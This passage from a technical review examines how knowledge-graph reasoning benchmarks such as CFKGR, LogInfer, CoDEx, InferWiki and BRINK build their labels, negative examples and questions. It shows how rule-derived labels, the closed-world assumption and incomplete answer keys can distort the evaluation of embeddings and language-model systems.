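The program filters out some nonsense. For example, it requires that the subject of the conclusion already has some value for the relation, and that the object already appears as a value for something else. For the relations "part of" and "member of", an entity must share a type with the one it replaces, which rules out the supposition that Iraq is part of the Quarrymen, the band that became the Beatles. But these checks can show only that an entity is of a suitable kind, not that the conclusion would follow from the supposition.

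To justify the labels, Zellinger and colleagues rely on their "logic-world assumption", that plausible changes to a graph mostly follow regularities that rules can express. Even if it is correct, the assumption does not justify the labels, because it implies only that most plausible changes are conclusions of some rule. The labels require the reverse, that most conclusions of the 26 rules in the test set are plausible changes. A set of rules that covered every plausible change could still contain many bad rules.

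Zellinger and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the rules' confidence. The program creates up to 25 suppositions for each condition of a rule, or 50 per rule, regardless of confidence or support. The weak film rule can therefore produce as many items as the high-scoring founder rule, and both sets of conclusions receive the same label.

Using confidence would have helped only partly, because confidence describes combinations of facts already in the graph, whereas CFKGR creates new ones. One item supposes that the singer Julio Iglesias is married to the actor Rachel Weisz, a British citizen. The expected label for "Julio Iglesias is a British citizen" is "likely". The rule that spouses share a citizenship has a confidence of 0.661 on the middle-sized graph, probably in large part because people tend to marry others from their own country. Iglesias could appear in this item only because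 the graph does not list him as British. Marrying Weisz might allow him to apply for citizenship, but the share of existing couples with the same citizenship is a poor estimate of his chance of getting it.

The film rule produces stranger items. In one scenario, Joe Frazier died in Moscow, and the context is that he was in the cast of *Encino Man*, a 1992 comedy that takes place in Los Angeles. Zellinger and colleagues do not name the rule behind this scenario, but the context suggests the film rule, because it is the only one of the ten rules whose scores they list that combines a film's cast with a place of death. If so, the conclusion is that *Encino Man* takes place in Moscow, and its expected label is "true". But a cast member's death in Moscow would not change where an existing film takes place, so a system that sensibly rejected the conclusion would lose a point.

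This scenario passes all the entity checks, which require the graph to contain a place of death for Frazier, a setting for *Encino Man*, and something else that takes place in Moscow. The graph therefore already has a setting for the film, and the conclusion adds a second.

A bad rule mostly affects the label for its own conclusion, so other labels in the same scenario can still be correct. The statement Zellinger and colleagues print with the Frazier scenario is the far fact that the rapper E-40 is an actor. This is still reasonable to believe if Frazier died in Moscow, so the expected label "true" is correct. An overall score that pools all the test items makes the bad rule's effect hard to see.

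### Stipulating facts in an artificial world

Liu and colleagues avoid false positive labels by not claiming that their rules are true of the real world. Their method, LogInfer, tests whether a system can learn a pattern from examples. Some of the rules make no sense, such as their example "if X speaks Y, then X is located in Y". If the data contain the triple (Ada, speaks, French), the correct conclusion under this rule is that Ada is located in French.

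Such rules arise because the program often picks the relation in the conclusion at random. Liu and colleagues argue that rules that differ only in this relation are equivalent for learning. That is reasonable for an embedding that starts with random vectors, which contain no information about what "speaks" means, but it would be less reasonable for a language model, which has already learned a great deal about speaking and location and might reject the rule for good reasons.

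LogInfer builds partly artificial worlds by applying the rules to an existing graph and adding a sample of the new conclusions. The training data contains the whole original graph and 80% of the sampled conclusions. The remaining 20% is split equally between validation and testing. This split meets a requirement that Liu and colleagues set for any benchmark of this kind, that the training data include cases where both the premises and the conclusion of a rule are present, as well as the premises of each positive test item. They also require that negative examples penalize a system for learning the wrong rule.

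The sampling can make a label wrong even in the artificial world. The Freebase versions use at most 200 new conclusions per rule and leave any others out of the positive examples. The program could later pick one of those omitted conclusions as a negative example, although the rule implies that it is true.

Liu and colleagues say InferWiki fails their requirement about training because it puts the premises in the training set and all the conclusions in the test set, so a system never sees an example of a rule being applied. InferWiki's construction does not guarantee such examples, but the training data probably contain many of them. ConvE ranked the right answer first on 85.5% of the items in InferWiki64k where one relation implies another, which it could hardly have done without examples. The training set may contain them because a triple can be the conclusion of one rule and a premise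 of another.

Liu and colleagues used this method to build 37 benchmarks. Seventeen use the Freebase graph behind FB15k-237, and 14 use the graph behind WN18RR, which comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Each of these 31 benchmarks tests one pattern with one way of making negative examples. The other six use LUBM, an artificial graph about universities, with either 107 existing rules or the 19 of them that do not mention entity types.

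They tested eight systems. The table shows results on the Freebase graph for four of them: AnyBURL, two embeddings (BoxE and TransE), and R-GCN, a neural network that computes a vector for each entity from its neighbors' vectors. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's "true" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true items it finds).

| Pattern | Form of the rule | AnyBURL | BoxE | TransE | R-GCN |
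|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X R Y ⇒ Y R X | 97.9 | 94.9 | 56.2 | 96.2 |
| Inversion | X R Y ⇒ Y S X | 94.3 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 84.3 |
| Hierarchy | X R Y ⇒ X S Y | 92.4 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| Composition | X R Y ∧ Y S Z ⇒ X T Z | 92.3 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 74.9 |
| Intersection | X R Y ∧ X S Y ⇒ X T Y | 88.4 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| Triangle | three conditions on three entities | 87.1 | 85.0 | 92.1 | 87.0 |
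| Diamond | four conditions on four entities | 73.3 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 87.3 |

Half of the test items are true, so a system that always answers "true" gets an F1 score of 66.7. TransE scored below this on symmetry, which it cannot represent, and AnyBURL was only slightly above it on the diamond pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that systems generally handle symmetry, inversion and hierarchy better than the patterns with more conditions. Exceptions include TransE, which had its highest score on the triangle pattern, and R-GCN, which did better on the diamond pattern than on inversion. They found that BoxE and RotatE were the best embeddings overall, and that the rule miners AnyBURL and RuleN did best on the simple patterns but had no clear advantage on the complex ones.

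A high score on these benchmarks does not prove that a system has learned the rule. Often it has learned something else that gives the same answers on most test items. RotatE, for example, cannot represent a hierarchy in which every mother is a parent but not every parent is a mother, yet it had an F1 score of 98.8 on the hierarchy pattern in the WordNet graph. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the two relations as the same, as if "mother" and "parent" were synonyms.

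The rules that AnyBURL mined showed a similar problem. AnyBURL cannot express a triangle rule, because its rules have a more restricted form. Yet its rules logically implied 99.5% of the benchmark's triangle rules, and also 99.5% of the shorter rules that result from dropping some of the conditions. AnyBURL had learned rules that were too general. This is like learning that every parent is a mother, when the intended rule is that a parent who gave birth to the child is its mother. Such a rule leads to all the right conclusions along with many wrong ones, so the test reveals the mistake only if its negative examples include some of the wrong ones.

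Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, studied a version of R-GCN on new datasets they made with LogInfer. They call a rule sound for a model if the model predicts every conclusion of the rule in every possible graph. To make learning as easy as possible, they built a dataset from WordNet with an especially large number of conclusions from hierarchy rules. R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy on it, but they proved that no rule was sound for the trained network. R-GCN adds up signals from an entity's neighbors, and some of its weights are negative, so adding enough unrelated facts to the graph can always push a conclusion's score below the threshold for "true".

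Morris and colleagues also trained a version in which they set every negative weight to zero. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 99.67%, but 98% of the rules behind the dataset were sound for it, compared with none for the original network. Accuracy therefore did not show whether the rules were sound for a network. Soundness is a very strict standard, however, because a single artificial graph with a huge number of added facts is enough to violate it. R-GCN might still follow the rules in any graph it would be given in practice.

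Removing the negative weights lowers accuracy when rules have exceptions. A builder who stipulates the rules can include a condition that something is absent, as in "if X is related to Y by R, and Y is not related to anything by S, then X is related to Y by T". When Morris and colleagues mixed rules like this with ordinary hierarchy rules in the WordNet graph, R-GCN's accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 66.9% for the version without negative weights. Adding facts can never lower that version's score for a conclusion, so it cannot learn that an additional fact cancels one.

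The builder of an artificial world knows all of its rules, so an evaluator can also check directly which ones a system has found. GraphLog (2020) is a set of artificial worlds, each with a different set of rules. *R5* (2022) presents a rule-learning system and uses GraphLog to measure the share of a world's rules that the system recovers. It reports that R5 found most of them, while an earlier system, CTP, did not. This measure would reveal AnyBURL's overly general rules, but it only works for systems that output explicit rules.

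*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) also combines stipulated labels with suppositions like those in CFKGR. It trains language models on an artificial graph and then introduces a relation that contradicts it. A model has to combine the new relation with another it learned in training, while ignoring the stored fact that the new relation contradicts. The correct answer follows from the way the artificial world combines relations, so no item can have the problem of the Frazier scenario. However, because the graph contains no real films or bands, it cannot test whether a system knows that a death in Moscow would leave a film's setting unchanged, or that Jack White would be an unlikely member of a girl group.

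## Making negative examples and handling unknowns

Testing whether a system can tell true statements from false ones requires false statements, which knowledge graphs don't contain. A graph may record that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't record that Lyon is not. Rules from AMIE or AnyBURL can't supply such statements either. Benchmark builders therefore alter true statements and assume that the results are false. Three quarters of CFKGR's items come from such alterations, which don't establish whether people agree that the items are false.

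### Replacing part of a true triple

The most common way to make negative examples is random corruption. A program replaces the subject or object of a true triple with a random entity and labels the result "false" unless the graph contains it. This applies the closed-world assumption to a sample of triples. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) skips the check because a random triple is very unlikely to be in the graph.

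Most random replacements of part of a true fact produce nonsense. *KBGAN* (2017), a method for finding better negative examples for training, gives the example of New Orleans being in Louisiana. Replacing Louisiana at random might produce "New Orleans is in Barack Obama" or "New Orleans is in *Star Trek*". A system can reject both without knowing any geography, as long as it has learned that cities are located in places. Allowing only replacements of the right type could produce "New Orleans is in Florida", which is harder to reject.

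But plausible replacements are also more likely to be true. Suppose a graph has 17,000 entities, 200 of them occupations, and omits two of a singer's occupations. If a program replaces a listed occupation with a random entity, it will pick one of the missing two about once in 8,500 tries. If it chooses only among occupations, it will pick one about once in 100 tries. *HaSa* (2023) reports the same effect on WN18RR and FB15k-237. When the sampling favored replacements that a model scored highly, far more of the supposedly false triples were true facts missing from the training graph.

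The risk also depends on the relation. *CAKE* (2022) treats a replacement as certainly false if the relation allows only one value. New Orleans is in Louisiana, so it cannot also be in Florida. But replacing the city could give "Baton Rouge is in Louisiana", which is true. Languages are risky because a person can speak more of them than the graph lists, which also caused trouble for PCA confidence.

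### Hard negatives that people have checked

A builder can reduce this risk by having people check the plausible candidates. The two smaller *CoDEx* graphs come with more than 24,000 negatives that Safavi and Koutra checked by hand. They trained five embeddings and took each one's ten best guesses for the object of a triple. They kept the guesses that had the right type and were not in the graph, and labeled each one true or false. The false ones include "Chopin was a conductor" and "Vatican City is a member of UNESCO". (Vatican City is a World Heritage Site but not a member state.)

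The table shows how accurately the five embeddings classified triples from the middle-sized graph, half of them true and half false. For the middle column, the program chose replacements in proportion to how often they appear as objects in the graph.

| Model | Random replacements | Frequent replacements | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 98.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| ComplEx | 98.4% | 93.0% | 82.4% |
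| ConvE | 97.9% | 93.4% | 82.6% |
| RESCAL | 97.7% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
| TuckER | 97.7% | 92.0% | 82.3% |

TransE was the best model on random replacements and the worst on hard negatives, so the choice of negatives changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Part of the drop comes from how Safavi and Koutra found the candidates. Every hard negative is a false statement that at least one of these five models had ranked in its top ten, so the hard negatives are the models' own mistakes. The test would be easier for a newer model that makes different mistakes, which would make its advantage over the five look larger than it is.

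The label "false" is also broader than it sounds. Annotators were told to choose it if they found no reliable support for a statement, and also to choose it for "this person is a guitarist" if the person is known mainly for singing, even if they play the guitar. Two outside annotators agreed with the labels on 89.5% of 100 candidates. In most of the disagreements, *CoDEx* had "true" and the annotator had "false", and such candidates never became negatives. *CoDEx* had "false" and the annotator had "true" in only about 2% of the judgments. However, the outside annotators had the same instructions, so this check could not reveal a guitarist whom everyone had labeled "false".

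### Negatives that expose a wrong rule

A false statement can be plausible and still not show whether a system has learned the right rule. Liu and colleagues designed LogInfer's negatives to catch systems that learn, for example, that every parent is a mother, leaving out the condition that the parent gave birth. If Rosa is Ana's mother, random corruption might produce the statement that Rosa is a stranger's mother. A system with the faulty rule would correctly reject this statement because Rosa is not the stranger's parent, and its mistake would show only on an item about a father.

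LogInfer makes negatives in three ways. Suppose the graph shows that Rosa is a parent of Ana and gave birth to her, and that Maria is a parent of Ben and gave birth to him. Tom is also a parent of Ana.

- Relevance-based sampling takes a relation from the conclusion of a rule and combines it with any two entities from facts that satisfy a rule's conditions. It could produce "Ana is the mother of Ben", although the graph lists neither of them as a mother.
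- Position-aware corruption starts from a true conclusion and replaces one entity with another that has appeared in the same position of the same relation. It could produce "Rosa is the mother of Ben". A system can't reject this just because Rosa is not a mother or Ben is not a child.
- Query-guided sampling removes one or more conditions from a rule and applies what is left. Without the condition about giving birth, the rule implies "Tom is the mother of Ana", which becomes a negative example. A rule with only one condition has nothing to remove, so the program uses position-aware corruption instead.

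Liu and colleagues compared these methods with random corruption for eight systems on the Freebase graph. The scores below are average AUCs, in percent. AUC is the probability that a system scores a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 50.

| Negative examples | Symmetry | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | 90.9 | 96.0 |
| Relevance-based sampling | 88.0 | 91.7 |
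| Position-aware corruption | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Query-guided sampling | not applicable | 85.6 |

The averages fell at every step, but some individual scores rose. BoxE's score on symmetry went from 89.1 with relevance-based sampling to 92.8 with position-aware corruption. Rankings changed too. On intersection, TransE fell from first of the eight systems with random corruption to third with query-guided sampling. The systems had different negatives to train on each time, so the table does not compare the same trained systems on easier and harder tests.

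All three methods label a statement "false" if it is not among the benchmark's positive examples. In effect, they apply the closed-world assumption to the graph and rules together, treating whatever the rules do not derive as false. Suppose the graph records that Rosa gave birth to Ana but is missing the triple that she is Ana's parent. The full rule requires that triple, so it does not apply. If query-guided sampling drops the condition about parents, it produces "Rosa is the mother of Ana" and labels it "false". The builder of an artificial world may stipulate that this label is right, but it would be wrong for a real family.

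The limit of 200 new conclusions per Freebase rule is a particular problem for query-guided sampling. Anything that follows from the full rule also follows from the shortened one, so as Liu and colleagues define the procedure, conclusions left out of the positive examples go into the pool of possible negatives. In their Freebase benchmark for the triangle pattern, the positive examples include 39,808 new conclusions from 200 rules, and the limit allows 40,000. Nearly every rule therefore reached the limit, and many probably had more than 200 conclusions. A system that had learned these rules perfectly would lose points for accepting the omitted conclusions that were used as negatives. Some of the low scores on complex patterns may come from these labels rather than from poor learning.

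### False or unknown

Benchmark builders can add an "unknown" label to avoid calling every unsupported statement false. Cao and colleagues did this for InferWiki, where people labeled the 4,053 conclusions missing from Wikidata as positive, negative or unknown.

The annotators first decided whether a statement was correct, using any source they liked, and marked it incorrect if they found no evidence for it. They then checked each incorrect statement against only the related facts from the benchmark, and labeled it "unknown" if those facts did not settle the question. So an "unknown" item in InferWiki, such as the statement that Mary works in London, is one that people judged false but that cannot be shown false from the training data.

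Whether an item is labeled "negative" or "unknown" can depend on a rule. One negative item states that Roberto was born in Baton. The training data do not give his birthplace, but they show that his sibling Renzo was born in Rome. This refutes the statement only if siblings have the same birthplace, which is often true but far from certain. A reader who rejects that rule would label the item "unknown".

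The check that found 84.3% agreement with InferWiki's labels covered 300 items, 100 for each label. Cao and colleagues then relabeled 100 items to study the disagreements, and people preferred "unknown" 85% of the time where the benchmark had "positive" or "negative". Those 100 items cannot all be disagreements from the first check, which produced only about 47. The result still suggests that people require more evidence than the construction procedure does before labeling an item "positive" or "negative".

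The larger version of InferWiki also needed extra negatives to balance the positive items. Cao and colleagues made these by random corruption, using only relations that usually have a single value, such as birthplace. They report an error rate of 15.7% for random negatives. Since 84.3% and 15.7% add up to 100%, and correspond to 253 and 47 items out of 300, both figures may come from the same check and should not count as separate findings. An error rate of 15.7% would be surprisingly high if it meant that random replacements had produced true statements about birthplaces. More likely, many of the errors were items that should have been "unknown".

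People verified all the negative test items in the smaller version. Cao and colleagues scored five embeddings on this version both with two classes, where "unknown" counts as negative, and with three, where a system has to identify the unknown items.

| Model | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 89.7% | 80.3% |
| TuckER | 86.1% | 70.9% |
| RotatE | 81.1% | 74.5% |
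| ComplEx | 81.1% | 72.3% |
| TransE | 79.6% | 71.1% |

About half of the items are positive, so a system that always answered "positive" would get about 50% on either test. TuckER dropped from second place to last, narrowly behind TransE. The paper also gives F1 scores for both tests, but they are not comparable because it averages them differently.

An embedding gives each triple a single score. Cao and colleagues turned these scores into three labels by setting two thresholds for each relation and labeling scores between them "unknown". This treats "unknown" as middling plausibility rather than a lack of evidence, but a statement can sound very plausible and have no support in the training data. The results were also very sensitive to the thresholds, and F1 was only around 10% with the worst choices.

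In the two-class test, all five embeddings did well on random negatives but much worse on the negatives that people had annotated, most of which were "unknown". A system that accepts "Mary works in London" is wrong, but nothing in its training data shows that it should reject the statement. Cao and colleagues say that such items may lead evaluators to underestimate the models.

### True answers missing from the test set

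Ranking tests don't need explicit negatives, but they treat every entity outside the known answers as wrong. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from FB15k-237. The question is which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the test answers are swimming and sailing. A model ranked both fifth, behind water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, so its mean reciprocal rank was 20%. But those four sports were also part of the Games. After Yang and colleagues added the missing answers they had found, the score rose to 82%.

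They also derived a formula for how missing answers affect this score. Suppose a question has N true answers, a share β of them is missing from the test data, and a model recognizes a share ℓ of all the true answers. The expected score is then approximately

(ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) ÷ (β(N + 1))

With 20 true answers, half of them missing, a model that recognizes half of the true answers scores about 0.22, and a perfect model scores only 0.28. Random variation can easily hide such a small difference, so a better model may score lower. The formula assumes that a model recognizes missing answers as often as listed ones. Missing facts may be more obscure and harder to predict, which would make the effect smaller.

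To find missing answers without judging every possible triple, researchers can use pooling, a method from the evaluation of search engines. They collect the top results from several different systems and have people judge only those. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, applied it to FB15k-237. (They are a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who built BRINK.) It involved four steps:

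1. They sampled 1,023 test triples, 5% of the total, and turned each into two questions by hiding its subject or its object.
2. They pooled the ten best answers from each of six models, which gave 21,469 new candidate triples.
3. A filter labeled 8,870 of these "negative" without human judgment, for example because an entity had the wrong type for the relation.
4. Annotators searched the internet to judge the other 12,599. Two people judged each triple, and a third decided if they disagreed.

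The annotators judged about one in seven candidates true, which raised the number of positive triples in the sample from 1,023 to 2,738. For instance, the test data listed American English as a language of European Americans, and the annotators added Spanish but rejected Mandarin. Under the old labels, ranking Spanish above Mandarin did not improve a model's score. An expert who relabeled 200 of the triples agreed with 92% of the labels.

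The new labels greatly changed the order of 13 models. Zhou and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For mean reciprocal rank, the tau between the rankings with the old and new labels was −0.23. Taking a 5% sample explains only a little of this change, since the tau between the rankings on the full test set and on the sample with its old labels was 0.79. The top model on the full test set came eighth with the new labels, while another rose from twelfth to fourth.

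These shifts look smaller when we compare the models' predictions. With the new labels, 12.5% of the top-ten predictions were true for the model that rose to fourth place, compared with 11.8% for the one that fell to eighth. The models scored so closely that a modest number of new labels could reorder them. The usual score also counts every answer equally, so questions with many answers gained weight as annotators found more answers. When Zhou and colleagues scored each question once, by its best-ranked true answer, the tau was 0.41 higher but still only about 0.2.

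Pooling also left unjudged any answer that none of the six models ranked in its top ten, so a model unlike those six may still get no credit for finding such an answer. Zhou and colleagues identify the 13 models only by letters, so readers cannot check whether the six that supplied the candidates benefited.

### Newer approaches

Careful labeling of a small part of a graph dates back to at least 2020, when *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh) introduced a nearly complete sample of the YAGO3-10 graph, with a hidden test set that was meant to grow. But many evaluators still rely on the incomplete graph. For example, *OMNIA* (2026), a system that uses language models to complete graphs, removes a random 20% of the triples and treats these as the missing facts to recover. A true statement that was never in the graph presumably counts as an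 error.

Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, instead model truth separately from whether the graph records it. Let p be the probability that a statement is true, and ρ the probability that the graph contains it if it is true. If the statement is absent from the graph, the probability that it is true is

p(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − pρ)

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that an absent statement is true is 0.67. If the graph records 95% of such facts (ρ = 0.95), the probability falls to 0.17, because the graph would probably contain the statement if it were true. The closed-world assumption is the special case ρ = 1, where every absent statement is false. If ρ is close to 0, a statement's absence is almost no evidence that it is false.

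Finding ρ is difficult. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that p and ρ can't be determined separately from a single incomplete graph, because a common kind of fact that editors rarely record looks the same as a rare kind that they always record. They therefore claim accurate probabilities only for the candidate sets they tested. A benchmark builder could still use the formula to decide which supposed negatives people should check first.

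Language models can now do some of this checking, but they differ in how often they label triples false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compares Llama 4 Scout, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of triples. They labeled similar shares "true" (79.9%, 76.2% and 83.9%, respectively). Llama labeled 19.9% "false" and none "plausible", while Opus labeled 1.7% "false" and 19.2% "plausible", and Gemini labeled 1.4% "false" and 11.7% "plausible". The paper attributes this difference mainly to Llama having to use fixed search queries, while the other two could write their own. A judge with a poor search tool may label a triple false just because it found no evidence for it. The instructions for *CoDEx* and the first step of InferWiki's labeling also told human annotators to treat missing evidence as falsehood.

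## Writing questions for language models from rules

An embedding can score a bare triple, but a language model needs a question in words. Turning (Justin Bieber, brother, ?) into "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" changes what a score measures. The wording may invite an answer other than the one derived from the rule. The model may have learned the answer from its training text, in which case it can reply correctly without using the graph or the rule. An evaluator also has to compare a free-text reply with an answer key, which is harder than reading a position off a ranking. Zellinger and colleagues ran into these problems when they tested GPT-3.5 on CFKGR's items, but BRINK is the larger case because its builders designed it for language models from the start.

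### How BRINK turns a rule into a question

Zhou and colleagues presented BRINK in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics. They built it from three graphs: Family, a synthetic graph of relatives; FB15k-237; and Wikidata5m, an extract of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities. The procedure has five steps:

1. AMIE3 mines rules from the graph. It keeps a rule if its standard confidence is at least 0.3, its PCA confidence is at least 0.4, and it accounts for at least 10% of the known facts of the relation in its head.
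2. A program looks for cases where the graph contains both the body and the head of a rule. In one case from FB15k-237, the film *Annie Hall* is from the United States, the United States contains New York, and New York reports its GDP in US dollars. The head is that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars.
3. The program deletes the head and keeps the body. It skips any deletion that would remove a fact needed for another question.
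4. GPT-4 receives the deleted triple and writes a question that names one of its two entities and asks for the other. The program chooses at random which one to ask for.
5. The program thins out questions with very common answers. It then looks up every other correct answer in the original graph, so that a person with four brothers has four correct answers.

| Graph | Rules | Triples | Deleted triples | Questions |
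|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 145 | 17,615 | 1,830 | 2,165 |
| FB15k-237 | 1,066 | 204,087 | 5,904 | 5,449 |
| Wikidata5m | 235 | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 34,651 |

The rules here determine which facts become questions, not whether those facts are true, so "US dollars" would be the correct answer about *Annie Hall* even if the rule were nonsense. The rules are also the basis for claiming that the remaining facts are enough to answer the questions.

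Zhou and colleagues call their rules "high-confidence", although a standard confidence of 0.3 means the graph lacks up to 70% of a rule's predictions. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and found that lower ones let in unreliable rules, while higher ones concentrated the questions on certain relations. The PCA threshold of 0.4 would exclude CFKGR's film rule, but also its much better rule about administrative areas.

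Every question comes from a case where the rule was right. If a rule makes ten predictions and the graph contains three of them, only those three can be used as facts to infer. The other seven may include false predictions. BRINK can therefore show whether a system finds a conclusion that a rule supports, but it gives little evidence about whether the system can recognize when the rule is unreliable.

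Some rules also supply far more questions than others. The paper describes a limit of 30 cases per rule, which would allow at most 7,050 deletions from Wikidata5m. But the published graph has 32,101 fewer triples than the original, about 137 per rule, so the limit can't have applied there as described. A few broad rules could account for much of the largest dataset.

### Whether the remaining facts are enough

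BRINK's procedure leaves a path through the graph to every answer, but that path may not be sufficient evidence for the answer. One printed example from the Family graph is the question "Who is 139's brother?", where the numbers stand for people. The remaining facts are that 139 is the father of 14 and that 205 is an uncle of 14. Under the rule, these facts imply that 139 and 205 are brothers, but 205 could just as well be the brother of 14's mother.

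The Justin Bieber question has a similar gap. The path from Justin through his father to Jaxon also leads to Jazmyn, Justin's half-sister, and to Justin himself. To answer a question about brothers, a system needs each person's sex, which the two facts in the path don't include.

The form of the question hides some of this uncertainty. "Who is 139's brother?" presupposes that 139 has a brother, and a system gets no credit for replying that the evidence is inconclusive, so it is sensible to guess 205. If the question were "Is 205 the brother of 139?", a careful reader could answer "probably" or "can't tell", and the answers would show that the rule is weak.

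In other cases the remaining facts state the answer directly. One question is "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?", and the answer is Penelope Wilton. The program had deleted the triple (Penelope Wilton, spouse, Ian Holm) because the rule "if X is the spouse of Y, then Y is the spouse of X" could restore it. But the graph still contained (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton). This happens because step 4 picks the direction of the question at random. The paper presents one system's answer, "Marriage", as an example of failed reasoning, although the system had found the remaining triple and only failed to read the answer from it. Rules that only reverse a relation, or swap it for its inverse, make up 67 of the 235 rules for Wikidata5m.

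Zhou and colleagues checked whether the questions were answerable by giving two language models the facts in the path along with the rule, and counting how often the models named the right entity. GPT-3.5 was right 84% to 88% of the time across the three datasets, and GPT-4o 90% to 94%. These results confirm that the wording is mostly clear and that the path leads to the answer, but they can't confirm that the facts alone suffice, because the models were also given the rule. For example, a model given the film rule and told that one of the actors died in Moscow will presumably answer that the film takes place in Moscow. A better check would leave out the rule and see whether people, or a strong model, still arrive at the answer.

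### What systems find when the fact is gone

Zhou and colleagues tested six systems that combine a language model with a graph. RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever train on questions from the benchmark. PoG, ToG and StructGPT do not, and use GPT-3.5 to explore the graph step by step. All six named the target answer less often after its triple was deleted, but the drop was smaller for RoG and GNN-RAG than for the three systems not trained on the benchmark. In about 70% of the failures, the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer, and in the rest it retrieved one but answered wrongly. The latter could include some cases where there was good reason to doubt the rule.

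The choice of metric greatly affects the results for a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph (GoG), which uses its language model to supply missing facts from memory. The table shows the share of questions for which GoG named at least one correct answer and the share for which it named the target answer, calculated from the published figures.

| Graph | Any correct answer, complete graph | Any correct answer, incomplete graph | Target answer, complete graph | Target answer, incomplete graph |
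|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 60% | 58% | 58% | 16% |
| FB15k-237 | 46% | 20% | 26% | 5% |

After the deletions from the Family graph, GoG usually named a different brother, one whose triple was still in the graph. The first measure checks only whether some answer was correct, so it suggests that the deletions had little effect.

GoG did badly partly because Zhou and colleagues kept it from using the knowledge it relies on. In their main tests they replaced every entity with a random number, so Barack Obama becomes 39 and a model can't recall anything about him. They also ran tests with the official Freebase codes, which were no better than random numbers, and with ordinary names, which raised scores substantially. They conclude that the models rely on memorized facts.

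Memory is probably a large part of the explanation, but names carry other information too. "Jaxon" suggests a boy and "New York" suggests a place, so a model can discard unsuitable candidates without remembering the answer. Replacing real names with invented ones of the same kind would separate the two effects. The version of BRINK that hides names best excludes memory, but it also most rewards applying rules mechanically. Someone who knows the Biebers can correct a rule that leads to Jazmyn, while a system given only numbers has little information besides the rule itself.

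Newer systems have done better on the incomplete graphs. *GR-Agent*, from the group behind BRINK, reports that an agent with its own graph-searching tools outperformed untrained systems and roughly matched trained ones. The system in *Explore-over-Graph*, published in September 2026, trains an embedding on the incomplete graph, uses it to propose entities that might fill a gap, and lets a language model choose among them. On BRINK's Wikidata5m questions, its F1 score fell from 0.71 on the complete graph to 0.52 on the incomplete one. StructGPT fell from 0.81 to 0.40, and no other untrained system scored above 0.40 on the incomplete graph. RoG and GNN-RAG stayed above 0.6. All of these runs used ordinary names, so memory may have contributed to every score.

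*Explore-over-Graph* also measures memory directly, on two older sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and CWQ. Here the evaluators randomly deleted 40% of the facts needed for each answer, without using rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two language models, first with no graph and then with the damaged graph.

| Questions | Model | No graph | ToG, damaged graph | *Explore-over-Graph*, damaged graph |
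|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| WebQSP | GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| CWQ | GPT-3.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 | 55.7 |
| CWQ | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |

With GPT-3.5, ToG did considerably worse than the same model working from memory. With GPT-5.5 it did about equally well, so the graph added almost nothing. The paper argues that memory can't explain the new system's results because the model alone scores well below it. That is a fair description of GPT-4, where the gaps are 7 and 9 points, but the gap is only 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 on both sets and 1.9 for GPT-5.5 on CWQ.

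### Wrong answer keys and strict matching

A more basic problem with WebQSP and CWQ is that many of their items are factually incorrect. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets used to test graph-based systems. On average, 57% of the sampled items were factually correct, compared with 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, which is built from WebQSP. Most samples had 60 items, so the figures for individual sets are rough, but the difference between GrailQA (30%) and FreebaseQA (98.7%) is far too large to be due to chance.

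Some answers were wrong. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were out of date, such as Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, or incomplete, such as a question about American actresses that accepts only Lindsay Lohan. Some questions had no definite answer. WebQSP includes "What does George Wilson do for a living?", which could refer to several athletes, a character in *The Great Gatsby* or the neighbor in *Dennis the Menace*. These faults lower scores by different amounts. A system can still score a hit on an incomplete list if it names a listed answer, which helps explain how systems can reach 80% on a set where half of the items are faulty.

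None of these examples involves a mined rule. WebQSP's questions came from Google's search suggestions, and people wrote the answers. BRINK avoids the Andy Murray kind of error because each question starts from a triple and asks for its other entity, but it doesn't avoid the other errors. Its answer lists are only as complete as the graph, so a brother missing from Wikidata counts as a wrong answer. Freebase is no longer updated, so a model that knows more recent facts could lose points on the FB15k-237 questions when they use ordinary names.

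A benchmark with accurate labels can still be uninformative. FreebaseQA had the most accurate labels in the audit, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without a graph. Most of the questions are about a single well-known fact.

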